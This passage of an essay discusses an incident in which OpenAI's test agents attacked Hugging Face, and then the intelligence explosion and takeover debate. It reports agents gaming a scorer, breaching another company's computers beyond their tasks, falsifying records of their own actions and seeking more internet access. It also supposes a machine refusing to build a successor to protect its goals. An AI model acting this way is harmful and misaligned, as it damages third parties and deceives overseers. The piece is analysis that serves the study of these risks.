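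Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. These agents shared the aim of getting a passing score anyway. According to the Redwood researcher's summary, which has the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), they had a method of cheating that worked on every task within four hours. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got their answers, and the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

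The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks. They also worked on altering the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, in order to gain information for the other agents.

METR's account has limits. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

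Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, gave a sceptical reading of the case in an interview with Yascha Mounk. He said OpenAI had deliberately turned off its usual safety controls, which he considers reasonable in such a test, but had then put the agents in a badly designed environment that failed to contain them. He objects to any talk of the agents having independent goals and compares the case to a toy that turns out to be a choking hazard. He says the thousand agents were one program running many times over.

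METR's report differs on that last point, since the agents ran on several models, including one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Kaplan is right about the environment, but a gap in containment does not explain why hundreds of agents went through it and attacked another company. The explanation has to mention what they were trying to achieve.

Searle could say that the agents wanted nothing and that people had told them to score well. This fits the facts, but Hugging Face was attacked either way. Pinker can point out that the agents showed no lust for domination and that better engineering would have prevented the attack. The incident also supports his recent admission that he underestimated how recklessly AI companies would behave. But it counts against his confidence that a sophisticated society would never build a system that pursues one goal and disregards all others. A leading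 company had built something close to that, although it was testing the agents and had not put them in charge of anything.

For Bostrom's side, the case is an example of harmless-looking goals leading to harmful means. Nobody told the agents to seek access to other companies' computers or to hide their tracks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said in a podcast interview in September that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group, without any particular plan to cheat with it. That is close to what Omohundro predicted. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". It was still far from a takeover, and the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended.

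Knowing the cause of the behaviour would help most to decide between Pinker and Bostrom. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outside researchers to examine after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. If some training runs had rewarded cheating, developers could change them, as Pinker would expect. But if similar behaviour appeared in capable agents however they were trained, instrumental convergence would be the better explanation, and safeguards would be much harder to design.

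### What an intelligence explosion needs

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires machines to be good at research, whether or not they want anything. People can supply the reason for doing the research, since companies profit from better AI and already assign such work to the AI they have. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads would be the same if Searle were right and Claude wanted nothing.

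A takeover does not require an intelligence explosion either. People could give too much authority to what Dennett calls clueless machines, even with no further progress in AI. Conversely, research could become too fast for people to follow even if every machine did exactly what its owners asked.

Motives could still affect acceleration by giving machines a reason to stop it. Chalmers thought that an explosion was most likely to fail because people or machines decided not to build a successor. If Omohundro is right that capable machines tend to protect their goals, a machine might refuse to design a better one that could have different goals. The refusal would have the same effect whether or not it came from a real desire in Searle's sense. A machine without this tendency would do the work, so a lack of motives offers little reassurance.
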